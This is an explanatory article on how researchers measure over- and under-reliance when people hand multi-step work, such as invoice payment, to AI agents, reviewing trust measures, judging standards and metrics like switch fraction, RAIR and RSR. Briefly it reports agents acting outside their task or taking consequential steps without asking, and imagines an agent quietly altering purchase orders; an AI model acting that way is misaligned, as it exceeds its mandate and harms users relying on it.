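# Measuring appropriate reliance when people delegate multi-step work to AI agents

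## Delegating a workflow to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running code, searching a mailbox, filling in a form or sending a message. Most agents today run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual design as a loop. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit that its developers set.

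Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already on the market, uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to have write access to a computer, choose its own tools, and make consequential decisions without continuous user input. A program that only completes the line of code a developer is typing does not meet the Index's definition, and Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, excluded such programs when they interviewed 17 developers about working with agents.

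A workflow is a task with several dependent steps that together produce one outcome. Programmers also use the word more narrowly, for a system whose steps a developer has fixed in code, and Anthropic contrasts workflows in that sense with agents. The relevant sense for reliance is the ordinary office one, in which the workflow is the job itself, whoever or whatever does it.

An office worker who pays her company's suppliers might have an AI agent process the invoices each month. The agent works in five steps: it collects the invoices, matches them to the company's purchase orders, resolves any mismatches, schedules the payments and notifies the suppliers. Each step depends on the one before it, so a bad match can lead to a wrong payment and then a misleading email to the supplier.

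Designers, employers and auditors need to know whether the worker's checks catch errors and whether she rejects help that would have benefited her. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that such rules assume people can oversee these systems, and measurement is needed to show whether they do.

### How delegation differs from taking advice

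Most research on reliance began with a simpler arrangement, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. In studies of AI, the AI is the advisor, which makes a recommendation, and the person is the judge, who decides what to do about it. For example, a loan officer reads an application, forms a view, sees the AI's recommendation, and then approves or refuses the loan. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI. Twenty of them used a procedure with several steps, in which people typically answer once before the advice and once after it. Researchers can then use the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer to calculate how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer.

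Very little of this applies when the worker hands over the month's invoices. She delegates to avoid working out what each supplier is owed, so she has no first answer to compare with her last. She also commits before the agent has produced anything, whereas the loan officer can read a recommendation and refuse it. She eventually gets a long chain of actions, perhaps most of them fine and a few of them not. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raised a version of this problem even for ordinary chatbots. People accept one part of an output and reject another, and their reliance builds up over many exchanges, so researchers struggle to find the single moment of acceptance that the older measures need.

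Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and they stress that this comes with discretion over how to do it. Giving the agent some discretion is hard to avoid because people give instructions in a sentence or two. "Pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify what to do when a supplier bills for twelve chairs and the order shows ten. The agent will have to decide unless the worker has thought of this beforehand.

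The user of an agent must therefore judge both whether the output is correct and whether the agent should have taken the action at all (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026). A payment may go to the right supplier for the right amount even though the user meant to hold it back because of a dispute. Mittal and colleagues found many complaints of this sort when they searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. Of the 6,623 failures that their classifier identified, 7.5% involved agents that acted outside the task and 4.2% involved agents that took a consequential step without asking. An advisor that can only make recommendations cannot fail in either way. The percentages reflect what people choose to post about, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

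Some of the actions are also hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, separates reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it to someone outside the organisation or executing a financial trade. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. In the invoice workflow, though, such actions come at the end, when any earlier step may already have gone wrong. The worker can redo a match and can cancel a scheduled payment until the day it goes out, but she cannot unsend the email.

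### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is what a user feels or believes about an agent, and researchers measure it by asking the user. Reliance is behavior in which the user lets the agent's work replace their own work or judgment. The distinction goes back at least to a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See, which treats trust as an attitude people hold when they are uncertain and have something to lose. The worker expresses trust when she rates the agent four out of five for trustworthiness, and she relies on it when she lets the payments go out without opening the list.

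Trust is easily confused with reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two 2019 experiments that tested whether explaining an algorithm makes people trust it more. In the first, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. They measured trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and found that some explanations raised it. In the second, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found no effect. The results seem contradictory only because both teams used the word "trust", although the first measured a behaviour (reliance) and the second an attitude (trust).

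We can't infer whether people will rely on an agent just by asking if they trust it, because reliance has other causes. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task among them. On the last afternoon of the month, the worker may approve payments from an agent she distrusts because she has no time to do anything else. Or she may trust it entirely and still do the work herself because she is responsible for the payment run.

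Studies have found that people's reliance on a system does not always match the trust they report. In an experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable over time for one group and less reliable for another. Participants' dependence on it rose and fell accordingly, but the trust they reported did not change. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, found students who said they had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and who trusted human experts but seldom turned to them.

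Trust helps to predict reliance. In the simulations described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it, and people with more general trust in automation also delegated more. But workload or a deadline can override the effect of trust, so measuring trust is a poor substitute for observing what people did. It is an even weaker guide to whether they were right to do it, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) states that a trust score alone "cannot establish good judgment".

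The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to work on a data-science problem with a coding agent. Beforehand, each participant rated how involved they stay when they work with AI, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). The researchers then watched the recordings and rated each session on the same scale. The twelve participants with less data-science expertise rated themselves an average of 1.08 points higher than the researchers did. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it. The eight experts' ratings were close to the researchers', at 0.12 points lower on average. One designer, who had given themselves a 4, sent the agent two prompts during the session, which the researchers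 rated a 2.

Trust in AI did not predict the quality of the work either. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their final work (a rank correlation of 0.68), but graders found their notebooks neither more complete nor more valid. The sample is small. The self-ratings also referred to people's usual work, and the task was unfamiliar to many of them, which may explain part of the gap.

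A questionnaire about behaviour instead of trust has a different problem, because users may not know the answers. Interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggested that users often don't notice their own lapses in overseeing an agent. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only about half described a specific failure. The kinds of failure they recalled were unrelated to the kinds they recognised from their own experience after reading a concrete example.

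Conversely, we cannot infer from a log full of approvals that the worker trusts the agent, because she can approve its work without trusting it.

### The delegation, supervision and acceptance decisions

Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a sequence of decisions. Someone handing over a workflow decides how much to rely on the agent at three main points: before it starts, while it works, and after it has finished.

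The *delegation decision* is the choice, before any output exists, to give a task to the agent or do it oneself. An observer can record which tasks users hand over, along with the instructions, permissions and limits they set. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept lists of things the agent must never delete, and many drafted a plan with the agent before letting it begin. The agent's logs don't include tasks that users do themselves, such as paying an invoice, so identifying what they chose not to delegate requires a list of all the tasks they could have handed over.

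The *supervision decision* is the user's choice to watch, approve, interrupt or correct the agent while it works. Logs record this stage in detail. Anthropic, for example, can see how long its coding agent, Claude Code, runs without a break, when users approve actions, when they interrupt, and when the agent stops to ask a question. An intervention is any act by the user that stops, redirects or changes the agent's work, whether a refusal, an interruption, a correction or a takeover. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, describes intervention as the behavioural opposite of reliance, the passive state in which the operator neither corrects the system nor takes over from it.

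That makes silence hard to interpret, because a worker who reads every step and finds nothing wrong leaves the same log as one who isn't watching. The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people programmed with an agent, therefore recorded where participants were looking and their bodily signals as well as what they clicked. In everyday work, people may not watch the agent much. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored an agent live, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

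The *acceptance decision* is the user's choice to use, change or discard the finished work. Researchers can compare what the agent delivered with what the user eventually sent on, and record which files the user opened and which tests they ran. Those developers talked about reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight, but they also took shortcuts when doing it. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. The invoice worker takes a similar shortcut if she reads the agent's summary without opening the payment file. Even if she rejects the agent's work, some suppliers will already have received their emails, whereas the loan officer can reject bad advice before it has any effect.

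People can rely heavily on an agent at one of these points and hardly at all at another, and many would like to. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults on 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, from booking travel to managing money. Respondents often wrote that they wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say.

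### Two ways to mishandle the invoices

Suppose the agent matches invoices to orders almost without error, better than the worker does, but handles mismatches badly. When an invoice and an order differ, it tends to change the order to fit the invoice.

An over-reliant worker tells the agent to pay every invoice and lets it settle mismatches of any size. She clicks "approve" on every prompt, and at the end she reads a summary saying that all invoices have cleared. A supplier who billed for twelve chairs and delivered ten is paid for twelve and receives a confirmation email. The agent had listed the changed order in its record of mismatches, but she did not open that record.

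An under-reliant worker remembers that the agent matched an invoice to the wrong order last spring. She lets it collect the invoices but spends two afternoons matching them to orders by hand, and makes more mistakes than the agent would have. Nobody complains because nothing visibly fails, and error reports don't record the lost time.

How much checking is too little or too much depends on the standard, and researchers use several. The same person can make both mistakes, rechecking every match in the second step, where the agent's work hardly needs checking, and accepting every mismatch without checking in the third, where it does. Her total checking time might still look sensible.

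## When reliance is too high or too low

Calling someone over-reliant means comparing what they did with what they should have done, and researchers disagree about what people should do. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed how several fields use the term and found that it commonly means either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Anyone with an answer key can identify a wrong output, but identifying undesirable delegation depends on what makes it undesirable. The agent might have been likely to fail, the user might have lost something they needed, or they might have preferred to do the job themselves.

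Every measure of over-reliance or under-reliance assumes one of four standards, usually implicitly. Under an *outcome standard*, over-reliance is accepting wrong work and under-reliance is rejecting correct work. Under an *expected-value standard*, reliance is appropriate if it had a better expected outcome than the alternative, given what could be known at the time. Under a *goal standard*, reliance is excessive when the user loses something they need to keep, such as an understanding of the result. Under a *preference standard*, refusing an agent's help need not be a mistake, because people may value doing the task themselves.

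### Four months of invoices

The standards lead to the same judgment in most ordinary cases, but to different judgments in four versions of the invoice worker's month. As before, her agent matches invoices to orders very well and handles mismatches badly.

In the lucky gamble, she knows that the agent tends to change orders to match invoices, but she still lets it settle every mismatch, however large. This month the invoices happen to be right and the orders out of date, so every supplier gets the correct amount.

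In the unlucky match case, she delegates only invoice matching to the agent. Over the past year the agent has mismatched 2 invoices in 1,000, while she mismatches about 20 in 1,000. This month the agent mismatches an invoice, and the company pays for goods that never arrived.

In one case, an agent prepares a file of payments and a user releases them without opening the file. The bank cannot recall the payments, but they are all correct.

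In the unexplained accounts, the payments are also correct, and she compared each amount with the invoice before releasing it. But the agent resolved the mismatches, and she did not follow how it did so. When the finance director asks why the company paid for ten chairs after ordering twelve, she does not know.

### Judging by the result

If reliance is judged by outcomes, her only mistake was in the month when her reliance was appropriate but she was unlucky, even though that was when she had the best reason to delegate. The month when she gambled and got lucky counts as acceptable.

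Most experiments nonetheless use some version of it. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 experiments into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments use what they call the traditional view, in which people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Another ten also take account of the person's first answer, and two look at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The same case can get different labels under different views. If a person starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view but goes unscored under the view based on first answers. If a person starts wrong and switches to correct advice, this counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the view based on influence. All three views score people against the correct answer, without taking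 account of what they could have known when they decided.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it a poor guide, among other things because nobody can apply it until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this standard following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

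A good score on this standard doesn't guarantee good work either. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when it is right. They accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves. Avery is then 82% accurate and Blake 55%, even though both have relied on the AI almost perfectly.

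The main advantage of the outcome standard is that it needs no probabilities. An auditor who has the payment file and the correct amounts can apply it, and a second auditor will reach the same verdict. To show that the lucky gamble was a bad bet, the auditor would need to know how often the agent mishandles mismatches, how often the worker does, and what each error costs. Few companies keep such figures, and for a new agent they don't exist. Luck also tends to even out over many similar decisions. If the worker gambles every month, some payments will eventually be wrong, and the auditor will count them. But she decides whether to delegate the invoices only twelve times a year, whereas an experiment can give each participant dozens of questions in an hour.

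The standard therefore fits best when the user is deciding whether to accept the agent's work, because the work exists by then and she can often find its errors by looking. When she is deciding whether to delegate, there is no work yet to judge as right or wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues still focus on results, but because much of what people ask of language models has no correct answer, they suggest asking whether the user reached the desired outcome. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and missing that outcome, and under-reliance would mean working without the model and missing an outcome that only the model would have delivered. This helps with open-ended work, but reliance can still be judged only in hindsight. The definition also can't identify under-reliance when a worker spends two afternoons matching invoices by hand and gets them all right, unless saving time was part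 of the outcome she wanted.

### How the same errors support opposite diagnoses

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a more damaging objection. In many studies, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more often. Yet when researchers sort the errors using the outcome standard, most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's wrong advice, which suggests people followed it too often.

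An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the worker has 100 disputed invoices and must pay or hold each one. The agent's recommendation is right for 90 of them. She would get 70 right on her own, and she gets 88 right with the agent's advice.

| | She follows the agent | She overrules the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right (90) | 86 | 4 |
| Agent is wrong (10) | 8 | 2 |

She made 12 errors. In 8 of them she followed wrong advice, and in 4 she overruled right advice, so two-thirds of her errors count as over-reliance under the outcome standard. But she would have made only 10 errors if she had followed the agent every time, so by that comparison she relied on it too little.

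The two diagnoses use different baselines. Sorting the errors measures the user against someone who is never wrong and would have avoided all ten of the agent's mistakes. Comparing her accuracy with the agent's measures her against someone who always follows the agent and would have made all ten, so the eight she let through don't count against her in that comparison. Her accuracy differs from the agent's only because of the six times she overruled it, and she was wrong in four of them.

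If she responded to the error count by overruling the agent more often, she would probably do worse, unless she also got better at spotting its mistakes. The problem grows as agents improve. Someone who always follows a very accurate agent will make few errors, but under the outcome standard every one of them counts as over-reliance, even if nobody could have done better.

The pattern also appears in real data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, which they cite among studies where errors came mainly from accepting wrong advice. In every condition they examined, participants would have scored higher by always following the AI. Guo's team also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the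 AI. Guo's team agreed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their scores very little and that most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

The 8 wrong decisions can still do harm, and 8 is the correct count for an auditor who wants to know how many of the agent's mistakes got past the worker. But that count isn't evidence that the worker should rely on the agent less.

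### Judging by what the user could have known

Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, in which people should accept the AI's recommendation when they can expect it to outperform them. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, that is the right decision, even if this is the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong. Guo and colleagues make the idea precise by replacing accuracy with expected payoff. They measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare that with how often an ideal decision-maker would. Using expected payoff also accounts for the size of a mistake. Choosing the slightly worse of two good options matters much less than choosing a far worse option, although an outcome standard may count both mistakes the same.

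By this standard, the lucky gamble is over-reliance but the unlucky match is not. That seems right, and it is the main reason to accept the extra work of estimating probabilities. Whether leaving the file unopened was over-reliance depends on the likelihood and cost of an error, not on whether this month's payments were correct. If one payment run in 50 contains an error that costs the company an unrecoverable £5,000, the average loss is £100 a run. Spending ten minutes reading the file would then be well worth it, provided she caught most of the errors. If only one run in 5,000 contains such an error, the average loss is £1, and she was right not to open the file.

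It is hard to say what a person could have known when she decided whether to rely on an AI. Fok and Weld ask what information her expectation of its performance is based on, and they offer several possibilities. She could use only the AI's past performance, or also consider the details of the case at hand, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. She could also take account of the AI's recommendation or its explanation, although Fok and Weld think explanations seldom help unless people can use them to check the answer.

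Before the work starts, the worker can base her decision to delegate only on the agent's record and the details of the job. She might delegate the matching but keep back invoices from a supplier the company is in dispute with. Once the agent has done the work, she can also use its answers to decide what to check. If its mistakes are nearly always decisions to pay invoices it should have held, she can accept its decisions to hold and focus on checking its decisions to pay.

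What she knew also differs from what she could have found out. If only her actual beliefs count, a worker who never reads the agent's record of mismatches can gamble every month and be blameless. If everything in the logs counts, she would have to audit them before delegating anything. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem because they analyse experiments, in which the researchers decide what each participant sees. Their ideal decision-maker makes the best possible use of the same information. In an office, nobody controls what a worker sees in this way, so whoever applies the standard has to decide how much she could reasonably be expected to find out.

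Even so, this is the natural standard for deciding whether to delegate, because the worker can apply it before she commits. It also applies to supervision, where she should check a step when the expected benefit of catching errors outweighs the time the check takes.

### Judging by what the user needs to keep

Under the outcome standard, nothing is wrong with the unexplained accounts, because the payments were correct. The worker did make a mistake by the expected-value standard, because she let the agent settle mismatches, which it handles badly. But even if the agent handled them perfectly, there would still be a problem, because she has to answer for the accounts and can't.

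In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that whether reliance is appropriate depends on what the user is trying to achieve. They studied programmers and treated understanding of the finished code as what users should retain. Some participants relied heavily on AI and still understood the code well, so heavy reliance is a problem only when the user loses that understanding.

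Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, draws a related distinction between oversight that only asks a person to approve or reject the agent's work and oversight that requires them to understand it. A person can do the first without understanding anything, as the worker did when she released the file unopened. If her company counts on her to check the agent's work, she relied on the agent too much, even though every payment was correct. Lumbroso doesn't object to quick approvals in themselves, since a one-word approval can follow careful thought if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. He proposes that agents record, for every consequential choice, what would have made them choose differently. For example, an agent might record that it paid for ten chairs because the delivery note listed ten, and would have paid for twelve if the note had listed twelve. Someone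 else could then check the note. The argument is conceptual, and Lumbroso offers the episodes from his own projects as illustrations, not evidence.

The law sometimes specifies what must be kept. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006, in *Part 15 Accounts and reports*, requires every company to keep records sufficient "to show and explain the company's transactions". This duty covers the company's records, not anyone's memory, so a good enough log from the agent might satisfy it even if the worker couldn't answer the finance director. The goal standard can't be used to judge reliance until someone has specified what must be kept, and whether a person has to remember it or a file is enough.

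That is its main weakness, because the user loses some knowledge or practice in almost any delegation, and a critic could call all of it excessive. Padmakumar and colleagues also accept that the right amount of reliance for getting work done quickly may differ from the right amount for understanding it, and that someone has to decide which goal comes first.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer a way to separate serious losses from trivial ones. They distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from over-dependence, a longer pattern of letting a system replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. People who use calculators lose some speed at mental arithmetic, but this matters little because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Losing the skill of resolving mismatches matters more, because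 the agent is bad at it and a worker who has forgotten how to do it can no longer tell when the agent has gone wrong.

It is clearer to state a goal such as understanding separately from the expected-value standard and check whether the user still meets it. In principle, the payoff could include a value for understanding, but nobody knows what that value is, and some goals are requirements that can't be traded against time saved. For example, a company must keep proper records no matter how quickly it pays its invoices.

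This standard is most useful for decisions about supervision. The worker can learn why the agent changed an order by asking when it happens. Reconstructing the reasons for forty changes at the end of the month would take much longer, and she might not try.

### Judging by what the user wants to keep

A worker may know that the agent would do a job better and still want to do it herself, just as people cook when they could order in. The account so far treats her choice as a mistake, but it isn't necessarily under-reliance.

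The survey by Wheeler and colleagues gives some idea of how common such wishes are. Respondents each considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do it completely. They wanted it to do none of the task in 16.0% of answers, all of it in 15.0%, and part of it in the rest. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 9.7% for learning new skills. For personal finance, 18.7% of answers were for no automation and 17.0% were for full automation. A measure that assumed one right amount of delegation for managing money would treat many of these preferences as mistakes.

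But refusing help isn't always a matter of taste. Respondents who wanted little or no automation could choose from reasons that included enjoying the task and finding it personal, but also the consequences of AI errors and discomfort about sharing data. The preference standard justifies a worker's refusal if she says she likes closing the books herself, but not if she says the agent will get the matching wrong, because that is a claim about the agent that its record may contradict. The worker who matched invoices by hand because of one error last spring was acting on such a belief.

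The amount of automation respondents wanted was much more closely related to their trust in the agent than to their worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with an average increase of 0.47 points in desired automation, also on a five-point scale, while an extra point of worry went with a decrease of 0.08. These are associations between survey answers about imagined agents, and all the respondents had used AI before, so they are only a rough guide to what people would do. Still, they suggest that much reluctance to delegate comes from doubts about the agent, which may or may not be justified.

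Researchers can make the opposite error and mistake a difference in values for poor judgment. Guo and colleagues point out that people who seem to follow a poor decision rule may not share the payoff the researcher assumed. Paying participants for correct answers gives them all a reason to care about accuracy, but the invoice worker may also care about the one part of her job she enjoys.

The preference standard is of little use in judging the four months of invoices, since the worker chose to delegate in all of them. The exception is the file she didn't open. One respondent was happy for an agent to find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". If the worker felt the same about payments, then by releasing them unread she delegated a decision she had wanted to make herself.

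A person's preference for doing work herself is most relevant when deciding which tasks to delegate at all. Even then, other people's wishes may count too. If she spends two afternoons doing her household accounts by hand, the time is her own, but if she does the same at work, her employer is paying for it and may reasonably object. A log of undelegated tasks looks the same whether she distrusts the agent or enjoys the work, so the employer would have to ask her which it is before calling her under-reliant.

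## Agreement rates, switch rates and the measures built on them

The standard measures of reliance come from two-stage experiments, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people do this for forty speed dates each. Participants read about each pair and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. The AI's answer was a model's yes-or-no prediction. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on other dates, and gave the rest no figure. People followed the model more often when they had been told 90% or 95%, although it made the same predictions for everyone.

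The team defined two measures of how often people followed the model. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is how often people changed to the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it.

Agreement is easier to record than switching because people don't have to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and *Misplaced Trust* (2020) lists it among the most common measures of trust in machine recommendations. But much of it may not be due to the AI's influence. If a person and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 68% of the time without seeing each other's answers. For this reason, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, call the switch fraction the stricter measure. It was also more sensitive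 in the speed-dating experiment. After participants learned, halfway through, how accurate the model had been so far, Yin and colleagues found no reliable differences between any two groups in agreement fraction, but found them between five pairs of groups in switch fraction.

Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate shows whether people were right to follow the AI. In an experiment reported in *Why not both?* (2023), some participants knew that the model was right 91% of the time when it made a certain prediction. When they were unsure of their own answer, they switched to that prediction in 89% of trials, compared with 60% in a group with less information about the model. Switching that often was sensible because the model's prediction was usually right, but it would have been unwise with a less accurate model.

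### Separating good advice from bad

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) were an attempt to fix this. In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) began with the eight possible combinations in which the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right or wrong. They discarded the four in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because these don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

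RAIR and RSR cover the two remaining kinds of case. RAIR is the share of cases in which the person switches to the correct answer, out of those where the person starts wrong and the AI is right. RSR is the share in which the person keeps the correct answer, out of those where the person starts right and the AI is wrong. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) report both in *Knowing About Knowing*, along with *accuracy with initial disagreement*, the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct final answer.

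Suppose two users, A and B, each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI's help. Each initially disagrees with the AI in 40 of them. The AI is right in 25 of those 40 cases, and the user is right in the other 15. User A switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right and in 9 of the 15 where it is wrong. User B switches in all 25 and in 4 of the 15. Both keep their answers in the 60 cases where they initially agreed with the AI.

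| Measure | Formula | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 89/100 = 0.89 | 89/100 = 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 29/40 = 0.725 | 29/40 = 0.725 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | correct final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 26/40 = 0.65 | 36/40 = 0.90 |
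| RAIR | switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user starts wrong and the AI is right | 20/25 = 0.80 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| RSR | correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the user starts right and the AI is wrong | 6/15 = 0.40 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

The agreement and switch fractions are the same for both users, although B gets ten more decisions right. B switches when the AI is right and usually doesn't when it is wrong, while A switches often in both cases.

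Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two scores by dividing RAIR by one minus RSR, which compares how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often. User A scores 1.33 and user B 3.75. In a study of 400 people, the researchers used the ratio to test three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice. These mostly made people rely on the chatbot less, whether it was right or wrong. Only a plain reminder to verify the answer improved the ratio, and only on one of the two tasks.

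A single overall score can improve even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. RAIR and RSR are therefore best reported together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports both for an experiment with 200 people. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), explanations in that experiment raised RAIR but made no significant difference to RSR.

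The scores are easy to misread even as a pair. The 2022 paper treats 0.5 as the level of chance and an RSR below it as over-reliance, so user A, with an RSR of 0.40, counts as over-relying. But A got 26 of the 40 disagreements right, one more than A would have got by always following the AI. The same paper accepts that people should always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and whose errors follow no pattern they can detect. Someone who did so would have an RSR of 0, so RAIR and RSR share the weakness of the outcome standard.

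RSR also requires cases in which the AI is wrong, and there may be few of them. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants answered questions in batches of six, and the AI's advice was wrong on two questions in each batch. A participant's RSR for a batch was therefore based on at most two cases, and participants whose initial answers to both were wrong had no RSR for that batch.

### What researchers measure in practice

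Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 experiments from 729 search results. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and 9 used RSR. Eight reported agreement fractions, 8 reported switch fractions and 5 reported accuracy with initial disagreement.

Studies can use the same label for different measures, so a reader who compares "over-reliance" across studies needs to check the denominator first. User A switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 9 times. The review's formula for over-reliance divides these 9 cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 0.225. Dividing them by the 15 cases where A was right and the AI wrong gives 0.60, which is one minus RSR. The traditional view also counts errors that the person and the AI both made from the start. If there were 5 of those among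 the 60 initial agreements, A's over-reliance would be 14 out of 20, or 0.70.

The review finds that nearly all the measures come from classification tasks, in which every case has a fixed right answer and the user either accepts or rejects the advice. The text, code or images that generative AI produces often have no single right answer, and the same output can be worth more to one user than to another. Users can also take part of it, edit it or ask for another version. Raees and Papangelis call for new measures to deal with this but do not propose any. They add that most experiments study single encounters, with little attention to how reliance changes over time.

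The review does not cover delegation. All three views of appropriate reliance it describes assume that a person gets advice from the AI and makes the final decision, rather than handing over control.

### What delegation takes away

The measures depend on an independent first answer, one discrete output, a known right answer, and a visible choice to accept or reject. All four are at least partly missing from the invoice worker's month.

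Without a first answer, she has no initial disagreements, so her switch fraction, RAIR and RSR are all undefined (zero divided by zero). Her agreement fraction can still be calculated, and it is 1 if she releases the payment file unchanged, whether she checked every line or none.

Zhang and colleagues ran into part of this problem in 2020, when they asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before choosing between it and their own. The other half decided whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer, which the researchers called blind delegation. These participants couldn't know when they disagreed with the AI, so the researchers divided the number of cases they handed over by all cases instead of by disagreements. The two versions of the switch measure did not differ significantly, but they measure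 different things. The blind version counts handing over a case as reliance even when the AI would have given the same answer as the participant, while the other version leaves such cases out. Even the participants who delegated blindly had made their own prediction first, which the invoice worker never does.

Her agent doesn't produce one discrete output either. Suppose the file contains 300 payments and she corrects three amounts before releasing it. Her agreement rate is 99% if the unit is a payment, 0% if it is the whole file, and 99.8% if it is an action and the agent took five for each payment. Her behaviour is the same in each case, and the formula doesn't specify which unit to use.

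Partial acceptance makes reliance hard to measure even when the answer is a single number. In one task, Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate how many beans were in a jar. People often moved part of the way towards the chatbot's estimate, so the researchers had to decide how far counted as relying on it. People relied on the chatbot in 79.7% of trials if any movement above 1% of the distance counted, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt its estimate almost exactly.

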